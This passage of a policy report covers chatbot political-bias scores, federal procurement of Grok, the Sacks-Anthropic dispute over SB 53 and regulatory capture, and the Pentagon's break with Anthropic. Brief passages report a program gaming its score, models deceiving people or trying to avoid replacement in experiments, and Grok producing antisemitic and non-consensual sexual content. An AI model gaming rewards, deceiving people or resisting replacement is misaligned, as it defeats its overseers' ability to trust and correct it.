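| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | Not tested | Not rerun |

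OpenAI does worse than Google, xAI and Anthropic wherever they appear together, so the ranking may be informative even if the percentages aren't. In the rerun, which used stricter scoring, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers still showed at least some preference for the left, although most of them gave the other side serious consideration.

If strictly enforced, the truth-seeking principle would be harder for developers to meet than the neutrality principle. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.

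### Can any model be neutral?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers cannot achieve the neutrality they aim for, because a model has to take some kind of position on any political topic. Even refusing to answer can favour a side. For example, a chatbot that won't discuss a ballot measure helps whichever campaign gains from voters knowing less. Models also pick up leanings from their training data and from the people who rate their answers during training.

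*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) traces part of the argument to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that no institution could be neutral in its effects on what people come to believe. It also describes the drawbacks of practical substitutes for neutrality. Refusing to answer scored 100% on safety but poorly on usefulness. Presenting every reasonable view was fair but risked overloading the reader.

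Perfect neutrality may be impossible. That is a strong objection to a contract that requires a vendor to "ensure" neutrality, as GSA's June 2026 draft did. It is a much weaker objection to requiring reasonable efforts, because a buyer can still tell a model that argues one side from a model that explains both.

### The order, user demand and earlier work

Much of the work on neutrality began before the order. Anthropic says it has trained Claude on traits such as avoiding "strong partisan stances" since early 2024. It has also published bias assessments with its models since February 2025, which readers can check. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes several months of feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about two weeks after the order, too soon for the order to have shaped most of its training.

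By February 2025, Chinese researchers had also found that ChatGPT's answers were shifting to the political right. They asked each version the Political Compass questions more than 3,000 times (Euronews, 2025). According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*, they thought technical causes, such as changes in training data or moderation filters, were more likely than the industry's embrace of Trump.

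Companies that wanted customers in both parties also had a commercial reason to fix the slant, whoever was president. The Stanford study, which came out two months before the order, found that more users trusted models prompted to take a neutral stance.

The order most plausibly influenced changes that a company can make quickly. By November 2025, Anthropic had updated Claude's system prompt to call for even-handed behaviour. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, refused political quiz questions far more often than its predecessor. Both changes followed the order, but they also fit the traits that Anthropic says it was already training. The order seems to explain the publicity better. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Two rival companies also published bias scores within five weeks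 of each other while OMB was preparing its guidance, which looks like more than coincidence. The order probably changed what companies advertised more than how their models answered.

Musk's intervention is a simpler explanation for Grok's shift. In July 2025 a user on Musk's social network X asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilization was, and Grok named misinformation and disinformation. According to Brookings, Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead.

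### Grok and the enforcement record

*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that the order makes federal contracting a way to discipline developers whose models serve progressive goals. If that is right, we would expect officials to be lenient towards a faulty model associated with the political right, and Grok is the obvious test. In early July 2025, after an update meant to make it "less politically correct", Grok produced antisemitic and misogynistic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said this happened because Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

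Days later, on July 14, xAI was celebrating a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025). The contract is weak evidence about the order's effects, because Trump signed the order nine days afterwards and it allows exceptions for national security systems. A news report in the AI Incident Database also lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the same award.

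GSA's civilian deal for Grok is a better test of whether the rule affects what the government buys. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, confronted him with Grok's antisemitic outputs, and he agreed that Trump had signed the order to help avoid such behaviour. About two weeks later, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could buy Grok for $0.42.

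The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and two dozen other organizations asked Vought to suspend the deal. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) treats Kratsios's testimony as an official acknowledgement that Grok's reported outputs violate the order. That reading is fair for the outputs senators described to him, but he made no finding about Grok 4, the model on sale to agencies. He gave another senator only a conditional answer, also quoted by the government technology news site FedScoop: a model that wasn't truth-seeking or accurate "would violate the executive order".

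In response, a GSA official told FedScoop that a safety team had tested for systemic bias and looked for the root cause of the safety problems, and that another office had then cleared Grok 4 for use within the team's guidelines. This is roughly what the order's logic requires, since a vendor may correct a fault and keep the business. GSA's defense is weaker if the decision was not entirely its own. In an exchange published by her office, Senator Rosen cited a *WIRED* report that the White House had pressured GSA to approve Grok.

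Nothing in this record shows an agency rejecting, suspending or terminating Grok under the Unbiased AI Principles. In September 2025 an agency would have had trouble doing so, because OMB had not yet issued its guidance, and GSA's clause became mandatory only in October 2026. The coalition had a stronger argument under an April 2025 OMB memo, which already required agencies to stop using AI whose risks they could not mitigate. An agency could also reject Grok by buying another model, which would leave little trace.

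The objections grew after Grok began producing sexual images of real people without their consent. Public Citizen (2026) cited an estimate that it made about one such image per minute on one day in December 2025. At a House hearing recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked Kratsios whether agencies were still paying for Grok, and he said he had not been personally involved in that purchase.

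In February 2026 the Pentagon nonetheless agreed to allow Grok on classified systems, and xAI accepted the all-lawful-uses term. Some of the warnings had come from inside the government. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that GSA officials considered the model overly compliant and open to manipulation. Musk had admitted much the same fault the previous July. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, quoted reports that a National Security Agency review had found security concerns in Grok that other models didn't have.

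That same month the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic, whose Claude the military had until recently relied on more than Grok. The contrast suggests that accepting the condition on use mattered more to the Pentagon than reported faults in a model's answers. But officials may have examined those faults and thought they could contain them. Warren asked Hegseth for the xAI agreement and details of its safeguards by March 30, and those documents would help show which explanation is right.

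## Why did White House officials accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering and regulatory capture?

White House officials came to see Anthropic as an opponent during 2025, when it lobbied against parts of Trump's AI policy while selling Claude to his government. In October, Sacks accused the company of scaring people to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic helped shape a California safety law that suits it, but the law imposes very few requirements on small companies, and states were already passing many AI laws before Anthropic backed this one.

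Sacks objected to what Anthropic's executives said in public and which laws they supported, so the dispute is relevant to whether government favour depended on a company's speech. It had little to do with how Claude answers political questions.

### What each side said in October 2025

Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and runs its policy work, published a speech called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" on October 13. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he switched on the light. He argued that AI systems, by contrast, turn out to be real creatures when the light is on.

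Clark called himself an optimist about the technology but said he was also "deeply afraid", and explained why. In 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI, they wrote about a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It scored more points by circling, crashing and catching fire than by finishing the course. Clark thought that language models had the same basic problem, because developers train them on a score that only roughly matches what people want. He added that Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI tool, and that such tools had begun to write some of the code used to build their successors.

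His proposals were milder than his imagery. He wanted the public to force AI companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, mental health and model misbehavior. But he said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and that some crisis would surely come. This is the best evidence in the speech for Sacks's accusation, since it describes fear as a political opportunity. But someone who sincerely expected a crisis would also want a policy ready for it.

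Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

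A day later, Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee described the post as the latest sign of frustration that had been building for months (*Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025). Sacks denied that he was targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025).

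Others with a stake in the dispute soon joined in. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Hoffman said his firm, Greylock, had invested in the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks accused Hoffman of funding "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks. Sacks also accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

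Amodei responded on October 21, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed the company's government work, including its Pentagon award, its $1 offer to agencies and Claude's use on classified networks. He praised Vice President JD Vance's view that policy should maximize AI's benefits and minimize its harms. He also addressed "woke AI", citing a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less biased than most major rivals' models.

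Amodei's list supports Sacks in showing that Anthropic still had its federal business in October 2025, despite a year of open disagreement. The officials had attacked what the company said, but nothing in these exchanges shows that they had yet made any favour depend on it.

### A year of friction

Amodei had supported Kamala Harris for president and once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". He also skipped Trump's dinner for technology executives, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. But he attended Trump's AI and energy summit in Pennsylvania, and Anthropic sent other executives to White House events on health and education.

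The first serious policy fight was over the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the White House supported. Officials argued that fifty sets of rules would confuse companies and slow them down. In May, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against the ban. The company called it "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Amodei said that he preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that the ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

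By then, officials had other complaints, which they aired at a White House meeting that Albergotti described. Anthropic had hired two former Biden officials, Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, and a third, Ben Buchanan, advised it. Amodei had also irritated White House staff by predicting that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The company also employed Republicans in policy jobs, and Amodei later pointed to former Trump officials on its advisory council.

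Sacks still held the hires against Anthropic in March 2026. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, linked his complaint to a claim by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that the Biden administration had planned to confine AI to a few large companies under government control. On this view, Anthropic had hired the people behind a plan to shut out start-ups. The story rests on Andreessen's own account. The hires also worked on other matters. In December 2025, for example, Chhabra testified to a Senate subcommittee as the company's head of national security (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

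The administration and Anthropic both wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about chip exports. The administration agreed to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, hoping to keep Chinese suppliers out of the region. Buchanan, who had helped write Biden's restrictions on such exports, opposed the deal. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* applauded Trump's plans to speed up energy permits but asked for strict export controls. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

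Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and co-author of the AI Action Plan, attacked the people and groups around Anthropic. He spoke of an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using California to impose laws on the whole country. He also named effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes people focused on preventing an AI catastrophe. Two of Anthropic's early investors, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, fund causes associated with the movement. These links show shared concerns and some shared money, but not that the donors directed the company's lobbying.

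Finally, Anthropic restricted how law enforcement could use Claude. Two senior officials told Albergotti (2025) that the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because its policy prohibited domestic surveillance. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The officials complained that the policy did not define "domestic surveillance" and suspected that Anthropic was enforcing it selectively, based on politics. OpenAI's policy, by comparison, banned only "unauthorized" monitoring. Vagueness was a reasonable complaint for a customer, but the officials spoke anonymously, and Albergotti describes no case in which Anthropic allowed one administration a use that it denied to another. A similar disagreement with the Pentagon ended in February 2026 when Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's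 products (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Officials who oppose regulation would also have a simpler reason to be annoyed when a company supports it. Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, said in *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* that one major company's acceptance of regulation "makes everyone in the industry look selfish". Officials could hardly dismiss Anthropic as an outsider, as they could activists, because the government was using its models.

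### What would count as regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. A company's lobbying for a rule therefore amounts to capture only if the company influenced the rule, it gains something from the rule that others do not, and the rule harms its rivals or the public.

Even if Anthropic's executives believe every warning they give, they could still obtain a rule that protects their business at other people's expense. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how Baptists and bootleggers could both support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were closed. Sacks was in effect accusing Anthropic of being both.

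California's SB 53 is the best case to test, because Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back it and its text is public. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, two weeks before Sacks's post.

### Anthropic's influence on SB 53

Anthropic did have influence over the bill. Amodei said the company supported the bill's exemption for smaller businesses and "in fact proposed an early version of it". Anthropic's endorsement also let supporters say that a company subject to the law could accept it.

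But many others worked on SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener had written a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and SB 53 drew on their report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) names three advocacy groups as sponsors and lists dozens of supporters, including labour unions and children's organizations.

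The bill's opponents also shaped it. To meet their objections, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. If influencing the text were enough to count as regulatory capture, the trade groups that fought the bill would be as guilty of it as Anthropic.

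Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the governor's expert group, and Anthropic later recruited him as its chief global affairs officer. A critic could point to this move, and such moves deserve suspicion because people who advise governments may be thinking about their next employer. However, the group's report cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, and the exemption Anthropic proposed is one.

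### What Anthropic gains

Anthropic's own letter to lawmakers contains good evidence that the bill would benefit the company. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed. The company already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the new duties would cost it relatively little. Anthropic also warned that developers might cut back on safety to compete, and said the law would create a "level playing field".

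The law makes it harder for less careful rivals to undercut Anthropic, much as inspecting every kitchen in a city helps the restaurants that already keep theirs clean. The public also benefits if the safety work is worth doing. To establish regulatory capture, Sacks would need to show that the law burdens competitors more than it protects people.

Anthropic's cost advantage is also smaller than it looks. According to its letter, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. If compliance costs favour the largest company, they favour Google, which has far more revenue than Anthropic to cover lawyers and reports.

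### Whom the law burdens

SB 53 gives different duties to two groups of developers, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

| Developer | Main duties | Maximum penalty under the law's civil penalty clause |
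|---|---|---|
| Has trained no model above 10^26 operations | None | None |
| Above 10^26 operations, revenue up to $500 million | A short report on each new model, reports of critical safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers | None |
| Above 10^26 operations, revenue over $500 million | The same, plus a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and regular reports to the state on risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |

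The short report covers little more than a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, a website, and a way to contact the developer. Most companies would publish this anyway. Large developers must explain in their framework how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law sets no technical standard for the framework, but a large developer can be fined for breaking its own.

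Few start-ups come near the first threshold, 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching that threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million. Better chips will lower that cost, but a company that can spend that much on one model is not a typical struggling start-up.

Larkfield, the invented supplier of chatbots to government agencies, would probably have no obligations under SB 53 if it adapted another company's model. The definition counts the computing power a developer itself used, and fine-tuning normally takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training. If Larkfield trained its own frontier model while earning $60 million a year, it would have to produce the short report and the incident reports, but not the safety framework.

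The affiliate rule could cover some younger companies. The law firm Steptoe warned in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates could include major investors. A start-up with modest sales might then count as large because of its backer's revenue. But the law defines an affiliate by control, so an investor with an ordinary minority stake should not count.

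Business groups made the opposite complaint to Sacks, objecting that SB 53 exempted small firms. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told lawmakers that the bill should cover risky models whatever the size of their developer, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful ones. These groups had an interest in not seeing large companies singled out, but their objection still makes it hard to describe the bill as aimed at start-ups.

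They also thought a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive, and they feared that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the confidential reports on internal risks. These are fair criticisms of the law's design, but neither shows that Anthropic gained at its rivals' expense.

### Did Anthropic cause the wave of state laws?

Sacks's second claim is weaker. In 2024, by Albergotti's count, states considered 600 bills to regulate AI and enacted about 100. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* looked at Anthropic's lobbying and found little evidence that the company alone was behind the state laws.

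Most of those laws also differ from SB 53, the one that Anthropic supported. MultiState (2025), a company that tracks state legislation, called SB 53 the first of its kind because it regulates the developers of powerful models, whereas other bills target businesses that use AI tools. A law on discrimination in hiring would affect a start-up that sells hiring software more than SB 53 would. The most similar bill, New York's RAISE Act, was still awaiting the governor's signature in October 2025.

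Sacks has a better argument about the federal ban. Anthropic worked to defeat it, and the state laws would have mattered much less if Congress had passed it. One company's lobbying can hardly explain a 99–1 vote, though the fight may have been closer before the final vote. At most, Anthropic helped keep the states free to regulate, which falls well short of being "principally responsible" for what they did.

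### The better case for Sacks

The law as signed may matter less than the direction of policy. Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If meeting a set of safety rules cost $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, would spend about 0.07%. Each additional rule would widen that gap, and every state could write its own.

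SB 53's thresholds can also change. State officials must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature declared that smaller companies' models might need "additional legislation" in future. A start-up's lawyer therefore has reason to watch for changes, even if the start-up has no obligations under the law today.

Public alarm helps such rules pass, because legislators act faster when voters are frightened. The company that gave the warning is then well placed to shape the rules, since it has experts and a safety policy that legislators can copy. Anthropic's staff could sincerely recommend what they already do and still end up with a market that suits them.

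Sacks's later attacks focused on what Anthropic might want from the federal government. MRC Free Speech America quoted him in March 2026 as saying that the company wanted a "permissioning regime", under which businesses would need federal approval to release models or sell advanced chips abroad. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Licensing can keep competitors out in a way that a disclosure law cannot, because a new company has to wait for permission while established ones are already selling. SB 53 does not require a licence. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, without official approval.

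Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but safety rules can still leave a healthy industry with fewer new competitors, so the details of any federal proposal matter more than the comparison with other industries.

The charge of regulatory capture fits export controls better than it fits SB 53. Export controls deprive Chinese competitors of chips and may leave more chips for American developers, so Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in them. Sacks's complaint about permission to sell chips was aimed at a policy that Anthropic does support. However, Amodei said that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, and Republican senators such as Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley favoured export controls for their own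 reasons.

### The political price, and Sacks's own interests

Anthropic's defenders can point to the damage its position did to its relationship with the White House. A company that only wanted favourable regulation would have had good reason to court the administration, as its rivals did. Albergotti thought in May 2025 that Anthropic would have done better to try to influence Trump's executive orders than to fight the ban in Congress. By December, Amodei was in Washington trying to repair the relationship, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025).

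Anthropic's position hurt it politically, which makes a purely cynical motive less likely but doesn't rule out a commercial one. The company may have miscalculated, or it may have expected a different president to reward it later. Its reputation for caution also helps it recruit researchers who care about safety, an advantage that both Albergotti and Axios mentioned.

Sacks himself moved partway towards this view in the March 2026 interview, when he allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors. An ideological company can still support bad laws, but "regulatory capture" is a poor name for that.

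Sacks also had a stake in the debate. Axios asked whether it was hypocritical for him to accuse anyone of regulatory capture when he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests. His investments drew conflict-of-interest questions, and he denied any conflict. Investors in start-ups tend to gain from light regulation, just as established companies may gain from heavier regulation. His stake is a reason to check his claims about SB 53 against its text, which gives them little support, but it does not refute them.

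### Are the warnings false?

"Fear-mongering" suggests that Anthropic's warnings are exaggerated, while "regulatory capture" suggests that the company profits from them. Either can be true without the other. For example, a company that sells flood barriers can profit from flood warnings that are accurate.

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) interpreted Sacks's core claim as being that talk of AI safety is only a commercial tactic. But Clark and Amodei published their boat-race example in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so their concern did not begin as a sales strategy for Claude. The warnings can still benefit the company, since describing a product as dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Axios asked Anthropic whether it could honestly express fear while raising and spending billions to advance the technology.

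Much of the evidence on whether the warnings are accurate comes from outside Anthropic. The California committee cited the *International AI Safety Report*, the work of nearly 100 experts from 30 countries, which treats the misuse of AI and the loss of human control over it as serious subjects for research. The committee also described experiments in which models from several developers had deceived people or tried to avoid being replaced, but acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about how dangerous this behaviour is outside the laboratory.

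Some of Clark's claims are better supported than others. It is well established that models can pursue a score in unintended ways. His statement that he was "sure" the pile of clothes was coming to life is a metaphor that no experiment could confirm, and a critic could fairly call it alarming. Sacks's post addressed neither claim and attacked Anthropic's motives instead. Even if he was right about all of those motives, that would not settle whether the danger is real.

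## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the next day Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using it. The company had accepted most of the Pentagon's demands but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump and Hegseth announced measures that also covered agencies with no military role and companies with no part in the dispute, although the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a rival.

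### The contract before the dispute

The two limits predated the dispute. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Its usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later an award worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wrote in its *Complaint* (2026) that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

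The limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see what officials typed into Claude Gov and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its three million staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a term allowing all lawful uses by the Pentagon, its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

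### Hegseth's January strategy

On January 9, Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand general policy in an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), which gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Since this applied to all suppliers, it is evidence that the Pentagon wanted the term for its own sake rather than to trap Anthropic.

Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (models not reliably behaving as people intend). Anthropic was arguing almost the opposite about weapons.

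Hegseth put the contract term in the same paragraph where he rejected DEI and models with "ideological 'tuning'". He combined the two subjects again in his January speech on "woke AI" and Grok. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the Pentagon's account by Lopez, quotes him as saying the days of "equitable AI" were over. He then promised not to employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". He presented both kinds of AI as ideology getting in the way of soldiers.

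### The ultimatum and the refusal

On January 15, Amodei emailed Michael a detailed explanation of the proposed limits. He wrote that the limits were based on Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail and were not meant to second-guess the military. He also made his case publicly in a January essay that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in a *New York Times* interview on February 12. Michael responded through the press. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes his complaint that a company can't sell AI to the Pentagon and then not let it "do Department of War things".

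Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended. By her account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

At the end of the meeting he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the restrictions.

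Amodei refused publicly on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called Hegseth's threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The threats are less contradictory than he suggested, because an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, such as its only maker of ammunition, and the dependence makes the distrust worse. But this comparison fits the Pentagon less well, because such an army fears that deliveries will stop, and Amodei was offering to keep supplying Claude until the Pentagon had moved to another provider.

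Trump posted his order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth made his announcement a little over an hour later.

### What each measure did

The government took several separate actions over the next week, and they differed in whom they bound.

| Measure | Whom it addressed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's direction, February 27 | Every federal agency | Told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon |
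| Hegseth's contractor ban, February 27 | Every company doing business with the military | Forbade "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, without legal authority |
| GSA's removals, February 27 | Agencies buying through GSA | Took Claude off GSA's AI platform and purchasing catalogue and ended the OneGov deal |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, March 3 | Pentagon buyers and their contractors | Excluded Anthropic from purchases for national security systems |
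| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, March 3 | Pentagon buyers and their contractors | Excluded Anthropic under a second law, which other agencies can also use |
| Removal memo, March 5 | Pentagon offices and defence contractors | Ordered Claude off all Pentagon systems within 180 days |

Trump cited no statute for his direction, which bound his own officials but no private company. The direction applied even to agencies with nothing to do with defence, so the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

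Hegseth's ban on contractors was the broadest measure and had the weakest legal basis. The trade publication Breaking Defense took it to bar virtually any company that does business with the Pentagon from working with Anthropic. Anthropic told customers that night that Hegseth had no such power. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argued that a designation could affect only contractors' work for the Pentagon. The government's lawyer later agreed in court that the ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and answered "I don't know" when asked why Hegseth had announced it.

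Michael finished a four-page risk memo on March 2, the first working day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. Two letters reached Anthropic on March 4. They cited different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. According to Breaking Defense, § 3252 offers a streamlined process that only the Pentagon can use.

That statute requires the defence secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with that. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (Metz and Jenkins, 2026) thought the government had gone "far beyond" the least restrictive means.

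Suppose an aircraft-parts maker called Denholm uses Claude in three ways. Its chatbot, built on Claude, answers airlines' questions. Its engineers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help write software for a military command system. It also sells the Pentagon an intelligence system that runs Claude.

Hegseth's post forbade all three uses, but the § 3252 designation stopped only the sale of the intelligence system. The government's lawyer agreed that a contractor could still write software for a national security system with Claude Code under a general licence, a narrower reading of the designation than Anthropic had given its customers. Denholm's managers could not have known that on February 27. They might also have dropped the airline chatbot, because the Pentagon can quietly decline to renew a contract.

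The March 5 memo went further than the § 3252 designation, which covers only national security systems. It ordered the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks, so even a Claude-based tool for booking meeting rooms would have been covered.

Civilian agencies acted faster than the Pentagon. On the day of Trump's post, GSA announced that it stood with him against attempts to "politicize" national security work. PPC Land's *Anthropic sues US government over Claude ban and supply chain label* explained that Anthropic's loss of GSA's catalogue also closed off some state and local sales. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on March 2 that they were dropping Claude, and the State Department said it was switching its in-house chatbot to OpenAI. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Treasury Secretary Scott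 Bessent said he was acting at Trump's direction, and State Department staff gave the same reason internally. Those agencies were following an order rather than acting on faults each had found in Claude.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating on March 4, the day Anthropic received the letters. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, confirmed the next day that the two sides had been having productive conversations. Anthropic sued on March 9.

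### OpenAI's agreement

On February 27, OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work. The next day it published some of the contract's language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed the agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's original contract. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

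| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with listed laws |
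| Surveillance, added March 2 | The same | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought commercially |
| High-stakes decisions | No separate limit | None that require a human decision-maker under the same authorities |
| Technical control | None over Claude Gov once deployed | OpenAI runs and updates its own safety filters, in the cloud only |

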